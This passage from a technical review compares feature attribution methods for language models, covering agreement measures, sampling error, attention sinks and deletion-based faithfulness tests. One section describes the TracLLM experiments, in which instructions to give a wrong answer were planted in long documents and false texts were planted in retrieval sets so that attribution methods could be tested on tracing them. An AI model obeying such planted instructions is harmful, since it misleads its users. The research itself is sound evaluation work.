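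$$E[r_s] = 1 - \frac{m(m^2-1)}{n(n^2-1)}$$

For 20 tokens this is $1 - 3360/7980 = 0.58$, and for 1,000 tokens it is 0.015. For long texts it is close to $3k/n$, where $k$ is the number of top tokens the methods share.

| Tokens | Top-5 agreement | Spearman | Kendall's $\tau$ | Agreement on the top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.26 |

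The last column sets $k$ to a quarter of the text, as Krishna and colleagues did. That keeps chance agreement at 0.25, but it fills the list with tokens that both methods score low.

On a long text, two methods can also correlate highly while disagreeing about which tokens matter most. If both put the same 500 minor words in the bottom half of a 1,000-token text, and each orders the tokens within each half independently at random, their Spearman correlation averages 0.75 but their top-5 agreement averages only 0.01.

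Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, compare explanations with rank-biased overlap, which depends much less on length. If $O_d$ is the share of tokens that two attributions have in common in their top $d$, the measure is

$$(1-p)\sum_{d \ge 1} p^{\,d-1} O_d$$

The analyst chooses $p$ between 0 and 1, and a smaller $p$ puts more weight on the top of the list. With $p = 0.8$, the two methods with the same top five would score about 0.9 on 20 tokens and 0.86 on 1,000.

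### Smaller gaps between scores

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are complete, so their scores on a longer text may split a similar total among more tokens. If the total is 1, the average score is 0.05 for 20 tokens and 0.001 for 1,000.

Smaller scores are easier to scramble. Let the true scores be spread evenly between zero and twice the average, and let two methods each add independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. The ordinary correlation between the two methods is then

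$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true scores})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true scores}) + 0.01^2}$$

which is 0.89 for 20 tokens and 0.003 for 1,000.

It is a conjecture that real attributions behave like this. The correlation collapses only if the errors stay the same size while the scores shrink. If both shrink together, it stays at 0.89. A model may also rely on five tokens in a long text just as it does in a short one, and then the score gaps that matter don't shrink. Gradient norms have no fixed total to divide among tokens, so they need not shrink as the input gets longer. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* notes that methods differ in the scale and density of their scores, so any such effect would probably affect some methods more than others.

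### Too few samples

The evidence for sampling error is better. Bastings and colleagues ran LIME with 100, 1,000 and 3,000 altered copies of each text in their experiment with planted tokens. The table gives LIME's precision in finding two planted tokens on BERT. The IMDb reviews are about ten times as long as those from SST-2.

| Planted tokens | Dataset | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | 3,000 samples |
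|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token in context | SST-2 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Token in context | IMDb | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Ordered pair | SST-2 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Ordered pair | IMDb | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

As the number of samples grows, the gap between the short and the long reviews shrinks from 0.27 to 0.06 for ordered pairs and from 0.18 to 0.11 for tokens in context. The LSTM shows the same pattern, so much of LIME's difficulty with the longer reviews came from using too few samples.

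Bastings and colleagues conclude that most methods do worse on longer inputs. For tokens in context, even the precision of the L2 gradient norm, the best method on BERT, falls from 0.99 on SST-2 to 0.87 on IMDb, which has longer reviews. But for single tokens on BERT, gradient-times-input does better on IMDb than on SST-2, and the precision of Integrated Gradients with a mask baseline rises from 0.71 to 0.99. The two datasets also differ in ways other than length.

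These precision figures also set a lower limit on agreement. If two methods each put the planted token first in 99% of texts, they must agree on the top token in at least 98%. The gradient norm and LIME with 3,000 samples both reach 0.99 for single tokens in IMDb on BERT. So two very different methods can agree almost perfectly on the top token of a 200-token input when one token decides the output. Their Spearman correlation could still be as low as about 0.015 if they ordered the other tokens at random.

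Burger and colleagues tested LIME's stability without changing the text or the model. They explained the outputs of three BERT-type classifiers using between 1,000 and 7,000 samples, and compared each explanation with the one from the default 5,000. The average similarity was 82% and 84% on two datasets but 71.5% on IMDb, and they report that explanations of longer documents were less stable. On IMDb, below 4,000 samples, small changes in the number of samples altered the explanation considerably. As with KernelSHAP on AG News, this instability limits how closely LIME can agree with any other method.

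It's harder to say how many samples a text of a given length needs. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) proves that LIME's scores settle around fixed values, and gives a number of samples that is enough to guarantee this. For a document with $d$ distinct words, that number grows with $d^9$, so doubling $d$ multiplies it by more than 500. But it also contains a factor of about $10^{69}$ at LIME's default settings, so the bound is far too loose to show how many samples LIME needs in practice.

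*Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy* (2022) varied length alone in a simulation and found a small effect. It generated random masks for sentences of 20, 30 and 40 words and calculated the condition number of LIME's regression, which limits how much the regression can magnify errors in the model's outputs. Most values were below 7 for 20 words and below 13 across all three lengths. The simulation used no language model and stopped at 40 words, so it can't rule out a larger effect in documents.

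LIME's sampling may also add to the disagreement on long inputs. As Mardaoui and Garreau describe it, LIME picks a number of distinct words to delete, with every number from one to all of them equally likely. In a text with 20 distinct words, 10% of the samples delete only one or two. With 1,000 distinct words, only 0.2% do, or ten of the default 5,000. LIME's samples therefore give almost no information about small edits to a long text, which are all that occlusion measures. Monteiro Paes and colleagues limit how many units their version of LIME can change at once, and scale the number of samples with the number of units, for example ten samples per unit.

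### Repeated evidence

Long texts often contain several reasons for the same output. A review may call a film dull in one paragraph and tedious in another. Removing either word alone may not change the output, because the other is still there.

Consider two passages and an output that is 1 if the model has what it needs and 0 otherwise. Each passage gets these scores:

| Method | Either passage is enough | Both passages are needed |
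|---|---|---|
| Remove one passage | 0 | 1 |
| Keep only that passage | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ |

The first two methods give opposite results in both cases, even without sampling error. Gradients can miss repeated evidence too. The function $1-(1-x_1)(1-x_2)$ equals 1 if either input is 1, and its gradient at $(1,1)$ is zero, while Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline gives each input ½. If five passages are each sufficient on their own, each one's Shapley value drops to ⅕, which could rank them below a much less important passage.

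When LIME for text deletes a word such as "good", it deletes every occurrence, while single-token occlusion removes one and leaves the rest. A word that appears ten times can therefore get a large score from LIME and almost none from occlusion. The two methods measure the same thing for a word that appears only once, so repetition alone could make them disagree more on longer texts. Neither method groups synonyms such as "dull" and "tedious".

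### Documents of 10,000 words

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) tested several methods on much longer inputs in *TracLLM*. They took 100 documents from each of three datasets: MuSiQue (averaging 11,214 words), NarrativeQA (18,409) and QMSum (10,614). They inserted the same instruction at five random places in each document, telling Llama-3.1-8B to give a particular wrong answer. They then divided the documents into 100-word passages and had each method pick the five most responsible for the wrong answer.

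A second experiment used the question-answering datasets NQ, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. Wang and colleagues planted five texts with false information in the collection, then gave the model 50 retrieved texts per question. The table gives precision, the share of chosen passages or texts that were planted or contained part of a planted instruction.

| Method | MuSiQue | NarrativeQA | QMSum | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
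|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice (estimate) | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Gradient norm | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Remove one passage | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Keep only that passage | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| LIME, 500 samples | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Shapley, 5 or 10 orders | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
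| Shapley, 20 orders | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

The estimates for random choice come from the average lengths and the ratio of precision to recall, which implies that about six passages per document contained part of an instruction.

Repetition explains the biggest difference in the table. Removing one passage at a time finds few of the inserted instructions because four copies remain. Keeping only one passage at a time finds more of them because each copy is enough to produce the wrong answer by itself. In a further test with GPT-4o-mini, the wrong answer depended on two different inserted texts together, and keeping only one passage found just 14% of the relevant passages.

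Sampling explains most of the weakness of Shapley values. Wang and colleagues estimated them by adding the passages in random orders. On MuSiQue, using 20 orders instead of 5 raised precision from 0.68 to 0.95. With 20 orders, scores were higher on the long documents than on the sets of 50 texts, but the planted material differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

These figures also imply considerable agreement. On MuSiQue, Shapley values with 20 orders and the method that keeps one passage both included about 4.7 of the roughly six relevant passages in their top five. Their lists must therefore have shared at least 3.3 passages on average, a top-5 agreement of about 0.67, compared with less than 0.05 by chance. Methods can still agree on long inputs when a few passages clearly determine the output.

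Wang and colleagues suspect that the gradient norm failed because gradients become noisy in long contexts. Their results give little support for this explanation, because the norm did no better than chance with 50 texts on NQ either. The repeated instructions could have reduced the gradient at each copy, as in the formula above. Ordinary words may also have outweighed the inserted ones, because the method sums the L1 norms of all the tokens in a passage. If an instruction has 20 words with a norm of 3 each and the other 80 words have a norm of 1 each, the passage scores 140, not far above the 100 of a passage with no instruction. Repeating the test with one copy of the instruction, and scoring it separately from the surrounding text, would help distinguish these explanations.

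Wang and colleagues vary only the length, from 10,000 to 40,000 words, but they do so only to compare how much computation is needed. A direct test of divergence would add neutral filler to short texts in several steps and keep only the cases where the output barely changes. It would use enough samples for repeated runs to agree, and compare the methods only on the original tokens. If agreement on those tokens still fell as the texts grew, length itself would be responsible.

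### Position and word preferences

Some attribution methods favour certain positions or words even when nothing in the input predicts the label. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT to classify 20-token sequences with random labels. One dataset contained only full stops and commas, another mixed full stops with "table" and "the", and the third contained different punctuation marks in random order. Both models performed at chance, as expected.

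The study used ten training runs per model and the same six methods as Kamp's earlier work on phrases. Because the text contained no information, the top-scoring token should have been equally likely to fall at any position. The table shows how far two of the methods departed from this, on a scale from 0 (an even spread) to 1.

| Dataset | BERT, plain gradient | BERT, Integrated Gradients | ModernBERT, plain gradient | ModernBERT, Integrated Gradients |
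|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the", full stop | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Full stop and comma | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| Different punctuation marks | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

With ModernBERT on full stops and commas, the plain gradient was strongly biased towards the start of the sequence. Integrated Gradients was less biased by position but favoured full stops over commas. Methods with such different biases will often pick different tokens, and neither choice reflects anything the model could have learned about the labels. The biases also varied by model. On average, ModernBERT had equal or less position bias than BERT on each dataset but more bias towards particular tokens.

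This is evidence of position effects in short inputs, but we can't infer from it what happens in long ones. A second experiment used English texts of about 64 words, each made of three sentences arranged in every possible order. The classifiers detected statements about causes almost perfectly. For BERT, the token with the highest attribution was slightly more likely to be in the last sentence. Methods that favour opposite ends of a text might disagree more as the text gets longer, but this is a conjecture.

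### The first token in decoder models

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) found that in every layer except the bottom two, the last of 4,096 tokens often gave more than half of its attention to the first. In decoder models, the first token is often a special start token. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) attributes the first token's large share to the left-to-right design. Every later position can attend to the first token, and attention weights must sum to 1, so attention that isn't needed elsewhere tends to go there.

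A token can have a large attention weight and still contribute little. An attention step multiplies each token's value vector by its weight and adds up the results. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's value vector is unusually short. If the first token has a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.1, it contributes a vector of length 0.06. A word with a weight of 0.05 and a value vector of length 2 contributes a vector of length 0.1, so it ranks above the first token by size of contribution but below it by attention weight.

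Occlusion can rank the first token high for a different reason. Removing that token makes the other weights in this example grow from a total of 0.4 to 1, so each remaining token contributes 2.5 times as much. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) found that removing the start token from a model trained with it greatly reduces performance. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) switched off individual attention heads, the units that compute attention in parallel within a layer, in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Switching off the heads that attended most to the start token had little effect on scores on a test of general knowledge. The two results are compatible, because such a head may add little as long as the start token is there to absorb its attention.

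Researchers still dispute whether the first token is only a place to put spare attention. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites work showing that it carries global information that affects the output. If so, it may deserve a high attribution score. The first token also attracts attention partly because of its position. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) moved the start token to position 16 in three models, and both the start token and the new first token attracted attention.

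Gradient methods can also favour the end of the input. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) used a version of Integrated Gradients that holds the attention weights fixed, and found that the scores were usually too concentrated on the most recent token. This may be partly because fixing the weights ignores the redistribution of attention that makes the first token important under occlusion.

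One token can't do much to the rank correlation of a long text. If one method puts it first, the other puts it last, and they agree on the order of everything else, Spearman's coefficient is

$$1 - \frac{6}{n+1}$$

which is 0.71 for 20 tokens and 0.994 for 1,000. The effect on shares of credit can be much larger, as Nguyen's results for the tokens of the chat template suggest. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* also found that its measure of the effect tends to fall as texts get longer. Leaving the start token in place and excluding it from the ranking avoids most of the problem.

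### Passages instead of tokens

Scoring passages directly makes long inputs much more manageable. A document of 11,214 words has about 112 passages of 100 words, so a perturbation method can test each passage many more times than it could test each token with the same compute. Removing a passage also removes every copy of a fact inside it, but copies in other passages remain, so repeated evidence is still a problem.

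Even with passages, attribution can be slow. Computing Shapley values with 20 orders took an average of 71 minutes per answer on NarrativeQA, on a server with four A100 graphics processors. TracLLM, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, took 11 minutes and reached a precision of 0.96. To find the $K$ most important passages, it divides the text into at most $2K$ groups and scores each group. It keeps the $K$ highest-scoring groups, splits each in half, and repeats until each group is a single passage.

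This search can discard an important passage early. If one passage in a group raises the probability of the answer and another lowers it by the same amount, the group may score zero, and the search then drops both. Wang and colleagues prove that the search with Shapley values finds every relevant passage if $K$ is large enough, but their proof covers only cases where all the relevant passages are needed or any one of them is enough, and neither case includes passages that lower the answer's probability.

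Unlike the Shapley value, TracLLM's score for each group averages only the largest 20% of the contributions measured in different orders. If two passages are both needed, each contributes 1 when it comes second and 0 when it comes first, so its Shapley value is ½. TracLLM's average is 1 if enough of the orders put the passage second. This helps to find passages that only work together, but the scores no longer sum to the change in output. TracLLM then takes the highest of this score, the score from removing the passage and the score from keeping only that passage. This hides any disagreement between the three, which an analyst could have used to tell whether the evidence was repeated or jointly necessary.

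Adding up token scores within each passage takes less compute, but sums of gradient norms tend to be larger for long passages, just as they are for words with many pieces. Dividing by length corrects this, but it also averages away most of the effect of a decisive sentence in a long passage. *AttnTrace* (2025) uses attention weights to trace answers to passages, and reports much better results than earlier methods. Comparing passages only with one another may avoid much of the distortion from the first token.

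Monteiro Paes and colleagues start with sentences and then divide only the most interesting ones into phrases or words. One of their methods, a local version of Shapley values, saves computation by removing a unit only together with its close neighbours. If two neighbouring sentences state the same fact, each can get half the credit. If the sentences are far apart, the method never removes both at once, so each scores zero. Shapley values were meant to avoid this failure to credit repeated information, but a shortcut that makes them practical on long inputs can bring it back.

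Coarse units can also hide disagreement. Partition SHAP, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe it, handles long inputs by giving every token in a cluster the same score. If the top cluster has 50 tokens, which five rank highest depends on how the software breaks ties, so token-level agreement with another method means little. Agreement on passages is meaningful but less precise. In the documents with inserted instructions, two methods could both pick the right 100 words, one because of the instruction and the other because of the text around it.

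## Can a test decide which of two attributions is right?

No existing test can settle which of two attributions is right in general, but a test can show that an attribution fails at a particular job, such as finding a planted token that the model certainly uses. Most tests remove tokens and measure how the output changes, so the result depends on the choice of unit, baseline and target. The attributions often disagree because of these same choices.

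### Error or different questions?

Researchers have judged new attribution methods by how well they agree with established ones, reasoning that if two methods pick different words to explain the same output, at least one must be wrong. Neely and colleagues call this practice "agreement as evaluation" and trace it to Jain and Wallace, who argued in 2019 that attention weights don't explain an LSTM's output because the weights correlate only weakly with gradient-times-input and with the effect of leaving out each word. Later papers presented higher agreement with Integrated Gradients, or with the effects of removing words, as evidence that their attention scores were an improvement.

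On the opposing view, the methods measure different quantities and need not agree. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, illustrate this with simulated data from the equation

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4 + \text{noise}$$

where $X_1$ averages 0 and $X_2$ averages 2. Take a record with $X_1 = 1$ and $X_2 = 2.5$, and suppose that the network has learned the equation perfectly.

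| Method | Score for $X_1$ | Score for $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 1 | 2.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, average baseline | 1 | 0.5 |

All three rows are correct, though they rank the variables differently. The two variables tie under the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change. $X_2$ ranks first with the zero baseline, which gives the whole contribution, and $X_1$ ranks first with the average baseline, which gives the contribution compared with a typical record.

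Koenen and Wright then trained 200 networks on simulated tables and compared each variable's scores with its true contributions across 1,000 test records. With standard preprocessing, the scores from Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and the Shapley-based methods all correlated strongly with the true contributions. Koenen and Wright conclude that disagreement comes mainly from different baselines. But correlation is unaffected by constant shifts. The two baselines give $X_2$ scores of 2.5 and 0.5, and the difference would be 2 for every other record too, so the two sets of scores for $X_2$ correlate perfectly even though the baselines rank the variables differently.

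In the same simulations, gradient-times-input, which is meant to estimate a variable's contribution, did noticeably worse when the effects were non-linear. Part of the disagreement between methods was therefore error, even on simple data.

These were small networks on tabular data without correlated variables or interactions, whereas words in a sentence interact a great deal. Different baselines can't fully explain the disagreement on text. Neely and colleagues gave Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT the same baseline, the padding token, and the rank correlation between their attributions was still at most 0.22 on DistilBERT.

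### Should methods be judged by agreement?

Neely and colleagues argue against judging an attribution method by its agreement with other methods. Their first reason is that the established methods disagree with one another. On DistilBERT, an attention-based score had a rank correlation with DeepLIFT of 0.13 to 0.25, depending on the dataset. LIME's correlation with DeepLIFT was lower on all five datasets, at 0.003 to 0.15. Anyone who rejects attention-based scores for disagreeing with DeepLIFT should therefore also reject LIME.

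They also point out that two attributions can highlight the same important word and still have a rank correlation near zero, as in the film review with "technically". Finally, they question whether a single ideal ranking exists. If two words contradict each other and the model detects the contradiction, there is no reason to rank either word above the other.

Their alternative is to try several methods and have people judge whether the explanations match human intuition for the task. But if a model relies on a shortcut, a correct attribution should look wrong to people, and this procedure would favour one that looks more sensible.

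Agreement between methods can still be evidence that an attribution is right. Suppose two methods each rank the right token first in 70% of 20-token texts, and their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the other 19 tokens. When both pick the same token, it is the right one 99% of the time. Under these assumptions, a method that often disagrees with the others would be suspect, especially if it also proved to be the most biased. Kamp, Bakker and Blok found such biases in their experiment on texts with random labels.

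The argument fails when methods share a weakness. Layer normalisation probably affected gradient-times-input and zero-baseline Integrated Gradients in the same way on BERT. When a single token was planted in SST-2 examples, both methods usually missed it, while the gradient norm almost always found it. A majority vote among the three would have favoured the two methods that were usually wrong.

### Tests that remove tokens

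Most tests of faithfulness remove the tokens that an attribution ranks highest and check whether the output changes. Let $T_k$ be the top $k$ tokens. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the output when the analyst removes them, and sufficiency is the drop when the analyst keeps only them:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus T_k) \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(T_k)$$

A good attribution should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, but some papers reverse the sufficiency scale. Hong and colleagues, for example, define sufficiency as the confidence that remains, so higher is better.

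A deletion test removes tokens one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and plots the model's output at each step. A good ranking makes the curve fall early, so the area under it is small. An insertion test starts with an empty or masked input and restores the tokens in the same order, so a good ranking should make the curve rise early.

These tests can give opposite results for two attributions that are both correct. Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 0.5 probability of being negative without the words "dull", "tedious" and "slow". Adding "dull", "tedious" or both raises the probability by 0.3, and adding "slow" raises it by 0.1, so the full review has a probability of 0.9. Occlusion gives "slow" a score of 0.1 and the other two words scores of 0. The Shapley values are 0.15 for "dull", 0.15 for "tedious" and 0.1 for "slow".

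| Test | Occlusion | Shapley values | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, top 1 | 0.1 | 0 | Occlusion |
| Comprehensiveness, top 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Shapley values |
| Sufficiency, top 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Shapley values |
| Sufficiency, top 2 | 0 | 0.1 | Occlusion |

Each attribution wins twice, and changing $k$ reverses the result of both tests. Occlusion is bound to win the first row because that row tests the effect of removing one word, which is what occlusion measures.

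The analyst must also decide what removing a token means. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) replaces token embeddings with zero vectors, while Walker and Ewetz replace whole sentences with end-of-text tokens. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* notes that many implementations substitute a baseline token to keep length or tokenization stable. Choosing a baseline for Integrated Gradients involves the same decision. A deletion test with zero vectors will tend to suit attributions that also treat a zero vector as missing information.

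With generated text, the result also depends on how the change is measured. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) removes sentences from the input, has the model write a new text, and checks whether the new text still implies the original sentence. Comprehensiveness had a ceiling for every method because a model can often write something plausible from memory, so removing exactly the right sentence may change little. When the paper compared texts by cosine similarity instead, methods that match words did better because they benefited from shared words.

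A text with missing tokens may also be unlike anything in the model's training data. According to Sarpong and Commey, work on images by Hooker and colleagues shows that a model's poor behaviour on such inputs can account for all of an attribution's apparent success. Retraining the model on the altered inputs avoids this problem, but it takes a lot of computation and tests a different model from the one the attribution explained.

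*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* includes these choices in its definition of faithfulness. An attribution is faithful only with respect to a stated set of changes to the input, such as replacing tokens with a mask. Its scores must predict the effects of those changes within a stated tolerance. The changes must also be valid, which for masking means the model saw masked text during training. Two attributions that disagree can both meet this definition, each for a different set of changes.

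### Scores that keep more of the text

Two widely used tests, Soft-NS for sufficiency and Soft-NC for comprehensiveness, remove tokens at random, with probabilities based on their scores. Zhao and Shan introduced them in 2024 to avoid removing all the top tokens at once. In Soft-NS, a token with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of keeping its embedding and a 20% chance of having it set to zero. Soft-NC reverses these chances, so high-scoring tokens are usually removed.

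Both tests compare the model's next-token probabilities before and after the change. The distance between the two sets of probabilities, called the Hellinger distance, is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no token in common. Let $D_0$ be the distance when every embedding is zero, $D_{\text{keep}}$ the distance when high-scoring tokens tend to stay, and $D_{\text{drop}}$ the distance when they tend to go. Then

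$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\, D_0 - D_{\text{keep}})}{D_0} \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{D_{\text{drop}}}{D_0}$$

and higher is better for both.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* identifies a flaw in this procedure. In Soft-NS, the expected number of tokens kept is the sum of the scores, so a method with higher scores keeps more of the text, whichever tokens it favours. The table shows the original test scores for Llama-3.1-8B on IMDb reviews. Grad-ELLM, the paper's own method, combines gradients with attention, and Value Zeroing zeroes one token's representation at a time.

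| Method | Expected words kept | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Gradient-times-input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |

Random scores came second on sufficiency, ahead of every established method, because they kept about four times as many words as most of those methods. The flaw is much less visible for comprehensiveness, where random scores did about as well as the gradient methods.

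The correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average score equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens. Suppose method A gives three words the scores 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09, and method B gives them 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The rankings are identical, but A keeps 1.26 words on average and B keeps 1.8. With $\pi = 0.6$, the correction takes the square root of A's scores and leaves B's unchanged, so the two sets of scores become identical. The researchers repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

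The correction equalises how much text is kept, but the spacing of the scores still affects how often each word is removed. Scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 have the same average and order as 0.98, 0.42 and 0.40, but the top word is removed 10% of the time with the first set and 2% with the second. The corrected tests therefore treat scores as probabilities of keeping a token, although most attribution methods were not designed to produce such probabilities.

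The researchers applied the corrected tests to Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three classification datasets and two text generation datasets. For sufficiency, random scores now had the lowest average on both models, as they should. DeepLIFT had the highest average on one model, while the plain gradient and gradient-times-input tied for first on the other. For the most part, the curves for real methods differed from those for random scores only when more than half of the text remained.

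Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness on both models, but this is weak evidence that it is better. Its lead over DeepLIFT was 0.032 on one model and 0.003 on the other. The larger lead came entirely from BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions. Averaged over the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM scored 0.55, slightly behind attention and Value Zeroing at 0.57. The researchers also used results from these same tests to choose how many layers Grad-ELLM combines for each dataset and model. Random scores still beat at least two real methods on each model, so the corrected comprehensiveness test may not be reliable.

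Different methods came first on other tests in the same paper. With ordinary deletion, Value Zeroing did best on Llama and attention did best on Mistral. With insertion, DeepLIFT did best on Llama and the plain gradient did best on Mistral. Holding the attention weights at their original values during the corrected comprehensiveness test moved Grad-ELLM from first to seventh of nine on one model.

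Researchers still use the uncorrected tests. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports Soft-NS and Soft-NC among its main results, so differences in the average score could account for part of its method's lead. That method also came first on five other measures, so the flaw is less likely to explain the whole lead.

### When masking changes the tokens

Deletion tests can also go wrong when they alter the text before the tokenizer splits it. Han and Kim (2026) demonstrate this in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, but for models that read DNA rather than prose. The study has not been peer-reviewed.

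The models predict whether a 512-letter sequence contains a site where a particular protein binds. HyenaDNA reads one letter per token, while DNABERT-2 uses byte-pair encoding, so one token usually covers several letters. The deletion test replaces single letters with N, which stands for an unknown letter. An N inside a multi-letter token forces DNABERT-2's tokenizer to encode the surrounding letters as smaller pieces. Han and Kim counted the tokens in 20 random sequences.

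| Letters masked | Tokens in DNABERT-2 | Tokens in HyenaDNA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 111.5 | 513 |
| 20 | 142.3 | 513 |
| 50 | 186.2 | 513 |
| 100 | 253.1 | 513 |
| 300 | 445.9 | 513 |

HyenaDNA's deletion curve shows how the model's output changes when letters are removed. DNABERT-2's curve also includes changes that occur because the remaining letters are split into different tokens, so the areas under the two curves aren't comparable.

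Han and Kim argue that this effect makes attribution methods look more alike, because it occurs regardless of the order in which the test masks the letters. But the order could still matter. A DNABERT-2 token covers about 4.6 letters, so masking 20 neighbouring letters breaks about five or six tokens, while masking 20 scattered letters can break nearly 20. The test could therefore affect a method that selects one compact region differently from one that selects scattered letters.

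Tests on language models usually replace whole tokens, which keeps the number of tokens constant, so the DNA result applies more directly to tests that edit characters or words and then run the tokenizer again. For comparisons between models, Han and Kim point to Kurth and colleagues, who masked the same number of DNA letters in both models at each step. A test on prose could similarly remove the same whole words from both models' inputs.

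Han and Kim found a more basic failure for the protein CTCF. In the deletion test, the average prediction was 0.676 for the intact sequences, fell to 0.555 with 32 letters masked, rose to 0.767 with 128 masked, and ended at 0.596 with everything masked, so a sequence with no information left still counted as a binding site. At the first step, masking random letters also lowered the prediction more than masking the letters that Integrated Gradients ranked highest. For another protein, MAX, the fully masked prediction was only 0.032, so its deletion curve could fall. Running the model once on a fully masked input is enough to check whether the prediction falls when no information is left.

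### Completeness and deletion can disagree

Completeness requires only that the scores sum to the right total, so it doesn't test whether the right tokens received the credit. An analyst could give the entire total to the word "the" and still satisfy completeness. Doubling every score breaks completeness but doesn't change the ranking, so a deletion test would give the same result as before.

Nguyen compared the two criteria on OLMoE, the mixture-of-experts model for which Integrated Gradients had large completeness errors. The deletion and insertion tests changed 12 positions and compared the attribution's order with five random ones. The attribution beat the random orders for 91% of the generated tokens under deletion and 78% under insertion. Larger completeness errors were only weakly correlated with smaller advantages over the random orders (−0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion).

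Completeness errors were therefore a poor guide to how well the rankings did in these tests. Nguyen goes further and calls the rankings correct, but the results don't establish that, because a ranking can beat random orders simply by putting words such as "the" and "of" near the bottom. The size of the error still matters to anyone who reads the scores as shares of credit or adds up the scores of a word's pieces, because both uses depend on the total.

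Nguyen proposes that a test should remove only tokens that could receive credit, hold everything else fixed and measure the same output number that the attribution was computed for. For a complete generated answer, the analyst should measure the probability of the original answer instead of letting the model write a new one. Such a test is fair to each attribution, but it can't choose between an attribution for a logit and one for a probability, because each needs its own test. It can compare two methods that share a target and a set of eligible tokens, if the analyst can also justify one way of removing tokens.

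### Planted answers

Training a model to depend on a planted token, as Bastings and colleagues did, gives a much clearer standard. If an attribution is meant to find the only decisive token but ranks it last, it has failed, whatever baseline it uses.

Results with planted tokens may not transfer to natural text, where a model can combine many weak clues and repeated evidence. They didn't fully transfer from BERT to the LSTM either. A method that finds planted tokens may still order the remaining words incorrectly. Sarpong and Commey consider such tests especially useful for text, where many misleading cues are single words or fixed phrases, but warn that the planted rule must match the fault the analyst is looking for.

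A test that compares attributions with known facts about the data can mislead, because the model may have learned something else. Han and Kim compared attributions with motifs, the short DNA patterns that proteins bind to. For two proteins, TBP and SP1, Integrated Gradients recovered only about 1% of the known motif, less than expected by chance. But the models scored completely random sequences higher than real TBP and SP1 binding sites, so a high score evidently didn't require the motif. An attribution that left out most of the motif may have described these models correctly.

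Even when the true effects are known, which attribution is better depends on the question it is meant to answer. In Koenen and Wright's simulations, the plain gradient was among the worst methods at recovering how much each variable contributed to a prediction. But in another experiment, where only 10 of 20 variables affected the outcome, it identified those ten almost perfectly when the effects were linear.

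### What to report with an attribution

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. Several items apply directly to text. Under these, researchers should state the model, the output number being explained, the units that receive scores, how the scores were grouped or transformed, and the baseline. For a language model, researchers also need to report any foil, which tokens could receive credit, and how the analysis dealt with length.

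The table lists what another researcher would need to reproduce an attribution. The example is for a model that translates "The dog is black" and writes "noir".

| Choice | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unit and merging rule | Tokens, words or passages; whether the method scored them directly or the analyst merged token scores | Words; sum of the token scores |
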